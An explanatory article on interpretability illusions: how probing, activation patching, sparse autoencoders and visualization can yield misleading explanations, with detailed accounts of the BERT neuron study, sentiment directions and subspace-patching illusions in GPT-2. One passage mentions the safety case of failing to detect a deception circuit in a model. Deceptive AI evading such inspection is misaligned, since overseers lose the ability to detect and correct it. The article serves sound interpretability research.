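# Sources of misleading evidence in neural network interpretability

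## How researchers read a network, and where the reading can go wrong

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that looks inside trained neural networks to find out what they represent and how they compute their outputs. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Because nobody writes the computation those numbers carry out, researchers have to recover it from the trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys at length the many tools they have developed for this.

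These tools sometimes produce an interpretability illusion, which is evidence that makes an explanation of a network look valid when the explanation does not reflect the network's computation. The term comes from a 2021 paper on the language model BERT. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that apparently responded to emotion. The AI counterpart is a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. A simple classifier, working only from that network's internal numbers on 300 sentences from film reviews, still predicted whether the sentences were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy.

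### Activations, directions and the shared stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers in this field still use often, each activation has 768 numbers. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, so they can describe activations in terms of distance and direction.

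Almost all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it on:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

Follow this through the network and the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus every update so far. The field calls the running total the residual stream, and speaks of components that "read from" it and "write to" it. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what a single component contributed. (The sum leaves out a normalisation step, which researchers usually approximate as a rescaling.)

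Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers began studying directions in activation space. For a vector u of length one and an activation h, the projection u·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it measures how far h extends along u. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode many concepts as fixed directions, and the projection onto a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. A network may also represent more features than its activation space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so the projection onto one feature's direction also partly reflects other features.

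A feature here means a property of the input that a network represents, and a direction is only a candidate for one. Any direction, even one picked at random, gives a number for every token of every text, so calculating these numbers doesn't distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

### Four ways of reading

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides methods by where the researcher starts. A researcher can begin with a human concept and look for the part of the network that matches it, or take the network apart and then try to explain what each part does.

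Probing starts from a concept. Researchers label inputs for that concept, say as positive or negative, then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the network's activations and measure its accuracy. The most common kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability of "positive" as 1/(1 + exp(−w·h)), where h is the activation vector and the learned weights w also define a direction in activation space. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that later layers use it, and Barez and colleagues list causal claims among the inappropriate uses of probes.

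Activation patching is the standard causal method. It needs two inputs of the same length that differ in one respect, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on the other, replaces one chosen activation with the saved value and lets the remaining layers compute. The researcher then measures the change in the output, often as a change in the logit difference, which is the gap between the raw scores the network assigns to the right and wrong next tokens. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions. For a single unit vector u, a current activation h and a saved activation s, the new value is h + ((s − h)·u)u, which leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged.

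Dictionary learning takes activations from a large body of text, without labels, and returns a long list of directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, which has one entry per direction and is mostly zeros, and its decoder D approximately reconstructs h from z. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or another language model then names each entry after reading the texts on which it is most active, but the training objective does not measure whether the name is right.

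Visualization methods produce images or coloured text for a person to interpret. Feature visualization uses optimisation to build an input, typically an image, that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. A saliency map marks the parts of an existing input that matter most to the output by some measure. A simpler method colours the words of a text by their projection onto a direction in the network's activation space. None of these methods scores the interpretation, so the conclusion depends heavily on the viewer's judgment.

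### From raw activations to a published sentence

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, claim that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks, with positive at one end and negative at the other. The study is careful, and the claim may well be right. It also uses most of the tools above and documents each step, so readers can see where an error could have entered.

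The first source of error is the data. Tigges and colleagues fitted their directions to sentences from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", using 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. The direction they used to colour text came from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. It might track sentiment in general, praise of films, or some quirk of those adjectives, and testing it on sentences from the template cannot distinguish these possibilities.

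Researchers have to fit a direction to the sixty activations, and the fitted direction is a *stand-in model* for whatever the network does. Tigges and colleagues tried five fitting procedures. One subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one, another joins the centres of two automatically found clusters, a third takes the weights of a logistic-regression probe, and a fourth takes the axis along which the activations vary most. The last, distributed alignment search, adjusts the direction until patching along it shifts the output as far as possible towards the intended answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities with one another of between 72.6% and 99.1%, where 100% means identical, and none had a similarity above 2.4% with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpreted the five as noisy approximations of one underlying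 direction. Their agreement is decent evidence that the direction is not an artefact of any single fitting procedure, but it does little to rule out an artefact of the data, because all five procedures used the same adjectives.

*Human inference* enters when someone looks at coloured text and decides what the colours mean. When Tigges and colleagues coloured text by its projection onto a sentiment direction, the extremes looked like sentiment even in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. They then had GPT-4 label tokens from web text as positive, neutral or negative, and a human checked its labels only cursorily. Among the most extreme 0.1% of projections at either end, the labels matched the direction 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the fitting procedure. Readers must still extrapolate over most of the range, and Tigges and colleagues warn that this kind of reading is susceptible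 to interpretability illusions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists separating accurate explanations from "artifacts of human-imposed narratives" among the field's key challenges.

Tigges and colleagues therefore tried an *intervention*, patching along the direction in Pythia-1.4b, a larger open model. A patched activation combines one component from one run with the rest from another, a combination the network may never produce on ordinary text. The patch can then change the output through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but does not vary on the inputs under study. In a second experiment, they added increasingly negative multiples of the direction to the activations, and the completions became increasingly negative in sentiment. They were wary of pushing the network outside its normal range, but the smooth transition gave them some confidence.

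The researchers used two metrics, the average shift in logit difference and the share of cases in which the predicted sentiment flipped. These can give different results. On template sentences, the logistic-regression direction scored higher on flips (86.4%) than on the shift (71.1%). On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of real film reviews, the same method scored lower on flips (16.8%) than on the shift (30.8%).

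Researchers make a further inference when they write up a result, going from "changing this direction moves the answer" to "this direction encodes sentiment". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, object when researchers take that step without stating their assumptions. A good score shows that an intervention changed the output, but it identifies the mechanism only under further assumptions, for instance that the patch did not activate a parallel circuit and that the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. They chose the ten by hand and a single coder rated them, so the count illustrates the omission but doesn't measure how common it is.

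### Assigning a source

The source of an illusion is the ingredient whose replacement, with all else fixed, makes the misleading result change or disappear. Researchers can test for it by keeping the network and the claim fixed, replacing one ingredient, and checking whether the result changes. For the sentiment claim, the replacements might look like this.

| Source | A swap that would test it |
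|---|---|
| Intervention | Restrict patched activations to values that the network produces on ordinary text |
| Data | Use natural reviews, or tokens from the middle of the range and not only the extremes |
| Stand-in model | Fit the direction by another procedure to the same activations |
| Metric | Count flipped answers where the original study averaged logit differences |
| Human inference | Have readers who do not know the hypothesis predict the projection of new words |

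Tigges and colleagues' results already include some of these comparisons. On Pythia-1.4b, with the template sentences and logit metric held fixed, the direction found by distributed alignment search moved the logit difference by 109.8%. Directions from the other four fitting methods moved it by between 62.7% and 73.9%, and a random direction moved it by 0.4%. All five methods therefore found a direction with an effect, but the size of the effect varied, which is unsurprising because distributed alignment search optimises a logit difference. When real reviews replaced the template sentences, the effect fell to 47.0% for distributed alignment search and to between 17.8% and 30.8% for the other four. It seems safe to conclude that the direction has some causal role. The claim that it "mostly captures" the feature is stronger, and better support for it comes from a different experiment, in which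 deleting the direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on the reviews. The comparison of fitting methods by cosine similarity does not belong in this series because it used GPT-2 small, so any difference in results could come from the change of network.

Some misleading results have two sources. Distributed alignment search finds its direction by running the intervention, so if the direction turns out to be spurious, either a different fitting procedure or a stricter patch might remove the problem. One public dispute was roughly about whether the problem lay in the patching or the fitting. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that subspace patching can create illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the illusions seen in practice were artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained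 and evaluated their directions. Sources are harder to spot when each is enough to produce the misleading result, because the result remains until both are replaced. Replacing one source without effect therefore doesn't rule it out.

The test is harder to apply to human inference. A reader who draws a more cautious conclusion from the same evidence has usually changed the claim as well, so the swap has to keep the wording of the claim and change who judges it or the rule they use. The random-network control instead keeps every ingredient and replaces the network with one known to contain no relevant mechanism. If an explanation still appears, that is a strong sign of an illusion, though the control does not show which ingredient produced it.

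The five-way division is not an established standard. A limited search found no published scheme with exactly these five sources, but that is weak evidence that the division is new. The most similar framework, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describes any interpretability study by three choices: the questions put to the network, the set of admissible explanations, and the measure of error between the network's answers and the explanation's. Data and intervention together determine the questions, the stand-in belongs to the admissible explanations, and the metric is the measure of error. The fifth source, the step from a good fit to a published claim, falls outside the three choices, although the paper lists a mismatch between quantity and claim among its four failure modes.

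### Bugs, noise, partial truths and misses

Many wrong results, such as those caused by bugs, are not illusions. A bug is a mismatch between what the code does and what the write-up describes, and correcting the code removes it, whereas an illusion remains even when the code is correct.

Noise shrinks with more samples. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence intervals for intervention scores, defined as averages over stated sets of inputs and interventions. Applied to small image classifiers and to circuits in GPT-2 small, the method shows that some apparent differences between interpretability techniques lack statistical support. It also shows how much a score depends on the choice of interventions, which more sampling from the same interventions cannot fix. Part of the random-BERT demonstration was noise, since that paper also reports correlations between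 activations and sentiment that a standard correction for multiple comparisons would be expected to remove. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network are more troublesome.

An explanation can be true but incomplete without being an illusion. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, which generalise addition and include, for example, composing two reorderings of a list. One team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory, a second argued that this was incomplete and proposed an account based on cosets, and a third found both incomplete and gave a broader framework. It would be unfair to call the earlier accounts illusions, since the third team's framework includes them. The distinction is not always so clear. Wu and colleagues argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can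 meet the technical definition of an illusion that Makelov and colleagues use. If so, that definition rules out some explanations worth keeping.

Most of the known illusions are false positives, in which a method returns an explanation for something the network does not do. For example, when researchers compare a model before and after further training, dictionary methods can flag a feature as new even though training has only rotated the direction that represents it. False negatives get less attention but can do as much harm. A researcher may delete a component, see no change in the output, and conclude that the component is irrelevant, when other parts of the network have compensated for the loss. Low probe accuracy also does not prove that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues describe the case that matters most for safety, in which a team finds no circuit for deception in a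 simplified stand-in for a model and concludes that the original has none.

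## The BERT experiment and the spread of the term "interpretability illusion"

In 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google tested whether single neurons in BERT have meanings that a person can state. BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns text into vectors, which other programs can use to compare or classify passages. Many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of sentences, but many of those meanings disappeared when the researchers checked them on other collections. Their paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave the field the term "interpretability illusion", which it still uses for this phenomenon.

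### Neuron 221

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without training it further. The sentences came from four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 randomly sampled items from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence they kept one activation from the final layer, a list of 768 numbers, to represent the whole sentence.

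A neuron in this experiment is one position in that list. To study a neuron, the researchers sorted a collection of sentences by the number in that position and looked for a pattern in the ten highest-scoring ones. The pattern could concern topic, wording or form, such as sentence length, and had to fit at least three of the ten. Researchers still name sparse autoencoder features in much the same way.

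Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 activated most strongly on questions about the meaning of songs, including songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A reader could reasonably conclude that it responds to song titles or to the grammar of such questions. On the question-answering passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences included several that opened with a date, such as one about a football club's talks over a new stadium and another about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Only the sentences differed between the three cases, not the network or the neuron. Nobody knows what neuron 221 does in BERT, but these three patterns can't all be its one simple meaning.

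To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly selected neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
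|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The random sentences show that the annotators weren't imagining patterns everywhere. But the random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns were just as strong, even though there was no reason to expect BERT's training to assign concepts to directions that the researchers picked by chance. So a coherent pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is very weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

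The researchers also counted the distinct patterns each neuron showed across the four collections, merging descriptions that meant the same thing, and found an average of 2.5. This figure is less reliable than the percentages. The 25 neuron sets divide into 5, 8, 6 and 6 for the four collections, so each set seems to be one neuron in one collection, and the average probably comes from far fewer than 25 different neurons. Two annotators can also describe the same ten sentences differently, which would push the average above one even if each neuron had a single stable meaning. The experiment covered only the final layer in full, but the researchers also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and came to believe that the effect occurs there too.

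### Why the meaning changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes, which amount to an early sorting of illusions by source.

One source of the illusion is that datasets are idiosyncratic. A simple linear classifier could tell from a sentence's activation which of the four collections it came from, with high accuracy, so the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The highest-scoring sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region for each collection and tend to be about different things. Pooling the collections wouldn't necessarily help. When the researchers compared the top ten scores of two collections on the same neuron, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. When the ranges don't overlap, the pooled top ten all come from one collection, and the other collection's pattern doesn't appear.

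This explains why the patterns differ between collections, but not why patterns appear at all. To explain that, the researchers distinguished three ways a network might represent a concept such as mathematics.

- If mathematics is a *global concept*, there is a direction in activation space along which mathematical sentences become more common, wherever one starts.
- If it is a *dataset-level concept*, there is such a direction, but it works only in the region where the sentences of one dataset lie.
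- If it is a *local concept*, BERT places mathematical sentences close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

Any direction, even a random one, has ten highest-scoring sentences, and local concepts can make them look meaningful by accident. If those ten happen to lie in the same cluster, they will share a topic, such as mathematics. A reader will then conclude that the neuron represents mathematics, even though the sentences are just similar to one another and lie at the edge of the data.

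To test whether local geometry explained the patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances between each of those sentences and its ten nearest neighbours in the full activation space. If the two sets of distances match, the top ten sit together in one neighbourhood. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the meaningless ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), though it was weaker within the two Wikipedia collections (p = 0.090 and 0.064). They concluded that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. Both averages are very close to zero, however, so the test better supports local clustering as a contributing cause than as the primary one.

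A few unusual sentences strengthened the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest took up 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. A single question about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the next most frequent sentence asked for songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher. These sentences may partly explain why neuron 221 looked like a detector of song titles. But outliers do not fully explain the illusion, because it remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and then the most distant 10%, of sentences.

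BERT also seems to have some global concepts. To look for them, the researchers ranked each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, split the ranking into five equal groups and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with the 1.7% expected if the groups were in random order. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, so most of the trends depend on the dataset. That is still far more than the one pair in about 13 million expected by chance if the collections were independent. The words involved were mostly very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", so these neurons may track something closer to grammar or style than to a topic.

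The third cause is annotator error. The six annotators varied in how many patterns they reported, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. The researchers suspected that some patterns came more from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination" than from the sentences.

Two of these causes fit directly into the five-way division, idiosyncratic datasets under data and annotator error under human inference. Local coherence is a property of BERT, so researchers cannot replace it while keeping the network fixed, but they can replace the rule of reading only the ten highest-scoring sentences. The word-count test used the whole range of activations instead, and it found a few directions whose association with a word held in every collection. The study's clearest example of replacing one source is the change of dataset, which by itself changed the label on neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore mainly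 recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets. They also warned that trying to remove unwanted biases from sentence models using "bias directions" found in a single dataset could have unintended effects.

### Warnings before the phrase

Researchers worried about convincing but wrong explanations well before 2021. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, which gave their claims a "quasi-scientific" character. He distinguished transparency (understanding how a model works) from post-hoc explanation, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism. He also discussed proposed European rules on a right to explanation, and called it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing".

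Lipton also doubted that simple models are automatically easy to interpret. In a linear model, each input has a single weight, but that weight is not necessarily the input's effect. If a model predicts the risk of flu, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The model can be accurate in both cases. Similarly, the researcher's choice in setting up the study determines what meaning a reader finds in neuron 221.

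Similar warnings followed. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of the field, describes a trade-off between understandable explanations and complete ones, and cautions that some simplified explanations are "inherently misleading". In the same year, DeepMind (2018) reported that neurons with an obvious preference, such as "cat neurons", were no more important to a network than neurons with no preference a person could identify. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) has a section headed "Explanations can be misleading and we cannot trust them", which uses the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had fitted a model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race. According to this account, the fitted model missed a non-linear dependence on age, and the evidence for the claim disappeared once researchers allowed for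 it. On this reading, the error came from a stand-in model that relied on variables the original may not have used.

The closest precursor, Leavitt and Morcos's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), came six months before the BERT paper. Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied too much on intuition. Researchers looked at individual examples, found a sensory or semantic feature that made sense to them, and took it for an explanation. This habit, they wrote, risked "illusory progress" and had in some cases already caused it. Their case studies were saliency maps and the study of single neurons. They wanted researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. According to a Meta AI (2020) post from the same month, one reason single-neuron studies are popular is that it is easy to think of some neurons as the "cat" part of the network.

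Bolukbasi and colleagues ran roughly the kind of experiment that Leavitt and Morcos had asked for, in which a second dataset could contradict the intuitive claim that neuron 221 detects song titles. The two papers seem to have been independent, since the BERT paper cites neither Leavitt and Morcos nor Lipton. A brief search found no use of "interpretability illusion" before 2021. That doesn't prove the BERT paper was the first to use the term, but Bolukbasi and colleagues put it in quotation marks and introduced it as "a kind of" illusion, as people often do with a name they have just made up.

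The term "interpretability illusion" is easy to confuse with "the illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) applies the second term to users of machine-learning explanations. Participants were more likely to read unsupported information into explanations of decision trees than into explanations of logistic regression, although the stated information was equally comprehensible in both cases. The illusion of explanatory depth concerns a reader's confidence, so it can occur even when the explanation is accurate.

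### How the phrase spread

The name was not settled at first. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) surveyed seven papers on what the feed-forward layers of language models learn. It put the BERT result under its own heading, "Knowledge Illusion", and listed it as a method of analysis, alongside probing for grammar and treating neurons as memory cells. This makes the result look like another method for studying neurons, though it mainly showed a problem with a popular one.

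The phrase spread to work on subspace patching later in 2023, when Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can produce the predicted change in output by activating a dormant pathway. Their history of interpretability illusions starts from Lipton's general concern and includes a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some saliency methods gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained. It also includes work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components that compensate for a deleted one, so the term came to cover false negatives as well as false positives.

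Makelov and colleagues also attributed the BERT illusion to a different cause, subtle polysemanticity, meaning that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. If neuron 221 responds to questions about songs, to dates and to objects coming out of pockets, then each label is correct but incomplete. Bolukbasi and colleagues allowed for something similar when they wrote that neurons may encode "something far more complex" than a single concept. Their explanation from local clusters is more pessimistic, because it doesn't require the neuron to respond to any of the three things as such. The random directions are some evidence for this explanation, because they produced patterns as often as the neurons did, and a direction that training never singled out is unlikely to have learned several meanings. Each explanation could be true of different neurons, and the experiment doesn't show how many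 neurons fit each one.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, applied the phrase to simplified copies of a network that match it on familiar inputs but not on new ones. In 2024, an informal forum note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, used it for averages that hide the fact that an intervention works on only part of a dataset. The note's author had not heard anyone discuss this problem before. A commenter replied that researchers in explainable machine learning had already shown the same effect, described in other words, for several older methods over the previous five to ten years, including Shapley values and partial dependence plots.

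The revised 2026 text of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "interpretability illusion" most broadly, tying it to no particular method and treating the illusions that a random network can expose as only a subset. In the BERT experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised the direction. Their control tests whether a neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary direction, while a random network tests whether the explanation depends on anything the network learned, and a method could pass either test and fail the other.

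### Three senses and an objection

The term "interpretability illusion" covers at least three different mistakes. The BERT case is a mistake about meaning, in which a researcher labels a neuron but the label changes with the data. Makelov and colleagues were concerned with a mistake about mechanism, in which a researcher changes part of a network, gets the expected output, and wrongly concludes that the network normally produces its output through that part. Friedman and colleagues studied a mistake about generalisation, in which a simplified copy of the network is accurate on the inputs the researcher checked but inaccurate elsewhere.

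These problems need different remedies. Testing on more datasets is a good way to expose an unstable label, and it can also expose a simplified copy that fails on new inputs. It may not reveal a mistake about mechanism, because a patch can have the expected effect on every prompt and still work through a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use. To detect this, researchers have to trace how the patch reaches the output. A simplified copy can fail to generalise even if nobody has labelled any part of it, so more careful labelling would not prevent this.

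The main objection to the word came from Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues criticised. They wrote that they "reject the label 'illusions'" for what happens in subspace patching, and called these cases "simply discoveries about distributed representations", meaning representations spread over many neurons. They argued that if changing a direction changes the output, the network's weights really do connect that direction to the output, and a good method ought to find the connection. They thought the evidence for such cases in real language models was weak, but said that solid examples would be interesting and no cause for worry.

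Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the network's computation. Makelov and colleagues mean what the network does when it processes ordinary text, so a pathway that only a patch activates doesn't count. Wu and colleagues are also interested in *latent* causal structure, which includes what the network would do under an intervention. Someone who wants to control a model's output may be content with any direction that works, but someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answers without intervention needs the narrower definition, and a direction that works only through a dormant pathway would mislead them.

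Calling such directions illusions also means that a researcher who claims to have found a feature must show that the network uses it, in addition to patching it successfully. If they are discoveries, the successful patch is already a finding about the network and only needs to be described correctly. Makelov and colleagues applied the term "illusion" only to "at least some" of the directions in question. They accepted that a layer could in principle contain two genuine representations of the same feature whose effects normally cancel out, so that patching one would reveal something real. But they thought it implausible that this happens in as many layers as their results would require. Deciding whether a particular case is an illusion therefore depends partly on a judgment about how networks are likely to be organised, because the patching result alone can't settle it.

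None of this counts against the BERT result. Wu and colleagues themselves cite research on explanations of single neurons, which found that a neuron's activations can correlate strongly with a concept even when the neuron has little or no causal effect on tasks that use the concept.

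## Interventions and synthetic inputs that create behaviour the network does not normally show

Activation patching, ablation (removing a component's contribution) and feature visualization can all put a network into a state that it does not reach on ordinary inputs. Researchers usually measure the network's response correctly, but it becomes misleading when they take it as evidence of how the network handles ordinary inputs.

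### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen in subspace patching. As before, h is the current activation, s is the saved one, and patching along a unit vector u adds ((s − h)·u)u to h. For the patch to change the output as intended, h and s must differ along u, since otherwise (s − h)·u is zero and the patch does nothing. Changing the activation along u must also be able to affect the output. Both conditions hold if the network stores a feature along u and uses it. But they can also hold if u combines two different directions, one along which h and s differ and another that can affect the output.

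Take two perpendicular unit vectors, d and m. The vector d is *causally disconnected*, which means that the inputs differ along it but no later part of the network reads it. The vector m is *dormant*: later layers would respond to a change along it, but its value is about the same for all the inputs under study. Patching along d alone does nothing because no later layer reads the change, and patching along m alone does nothing because there is no difference to copy. Now patch along (d + m)/√2. The two inputs differ along this combined direction by (s − h)·d/√2, all of which comes from d. The patch adds that amount along the combined direction, so the activation moves along m by

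½ (s − h)·d

and the later layers respond. A difference that the network ignores has become a signal that it acts on. Makelov and colleagues also proved that an even mixture works best. If u makes an angle α with d, the movement along m is proportional to cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

Their smallest example is a network that takes one number, x, and returns it. The input weights (1, 0, 1) produce the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output weights (0, 2, 1) turn that into 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first hidden unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero, the second is dormant because it is zero for every input, and the third carries x to the output. If a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the saved and current hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4).

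| Direction of the patch | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), the unit that carries x | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 0), the disconnected unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), the dormant unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the mixture | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the mixture, the difference has a projection of 4/√2, and multiplying this by the direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden state. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, which is what a researcher looking for the stored value of x would hope to see. But the third unit still holds 1, and the other 4 comes through the second unit, which the network never uses.

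### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, using a task that other researchers had already studied closely, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed the milk to" and has to continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 small does this to a circuit of attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read that signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed very little, because the signal can travel past it in the residual stream.

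An MLP has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, and an output matrix then compresses these back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space have no effect on what the MLP writes. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that the search had not used.

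Two scores measure the patch's effect. The first is the average percentage by which the patch reduces the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. A score of 0% means no effect, and a score above 100% means that the model on average comes to prefer the wrong name. The second, interchange accuracy, is the share of patched runs in which the model's answer switches as the hypothesis predicts.

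| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Fitted direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

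Replacing the activation along the MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name. Yet replacing the entire MLP activation, which contains that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output also eliminated most of the direction's effect. If the direction had carried a signal that the network uses, removing that part should have made little difference. That part had a length of about 0.65 and the rest about 0.75, close to the even split that the theory predicts.

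There was much stronger evidence that the network normally uses the residual-stream direction. Every direction in the stream after layer 8 can affect some later component, so for this comparison Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it had no effect on the name movers' queries. The residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 to the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, against about 0.03 for random vectors. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote to it. This fits the transformer's structure, because every earlier component at a given token must pass its signal through the stream. An MLP is a side branch, so a patch there can add a signal alongside the one the network already uses. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream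 and then checking which components write to them and read from them.

In their most telling control, the researchers fitted a direction to the activations of an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the right size. They then patched along this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the output of the real one. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. Distributed alignment search could therefore find such a direction without using anything layer 8 had learned, as long as there was an MLP at that point in the network. The illusion also occurs with more than one direction. With 100 directions in the MLP, the reduction was 62%, and it fell to 17% when the researchers separated the disconnected parts from the rest.

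Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP lies between a component that writes a feature into the residual stream and another that reads it. An MLP's output matrix can write in nearly any direction of the stream, so some combination of hidden activations would write the feature, even if the network never produces that combination. This is the dormant part. The MLP also takes the stream as input, so its hidden activations vary with the feature, which provides the disconnected part. The MLP's non-linearity could scramble this variation, but in GPT-2 small the researchers found that it mostly preserved the geometry in every layer except the first. They demonstrated the illusion in only two tasks, so the claim that it is common rests largely on this argument.

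### Editing a fact where the network does not store it

The other task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues used 40 pairs of facts across 8 relations, all of which the model recalled correctly. For each pair, they fitted a direction to make the model give one subject the other subject's answer, for example continuing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The fitted directions had a strong effect, but it vanished without their disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. The difference between the two subjects' activations aligned closely with the disconnected part of the fitted direction (cosine similarity of about 0.9) and much less with the part that reaches the output (about 0.4).

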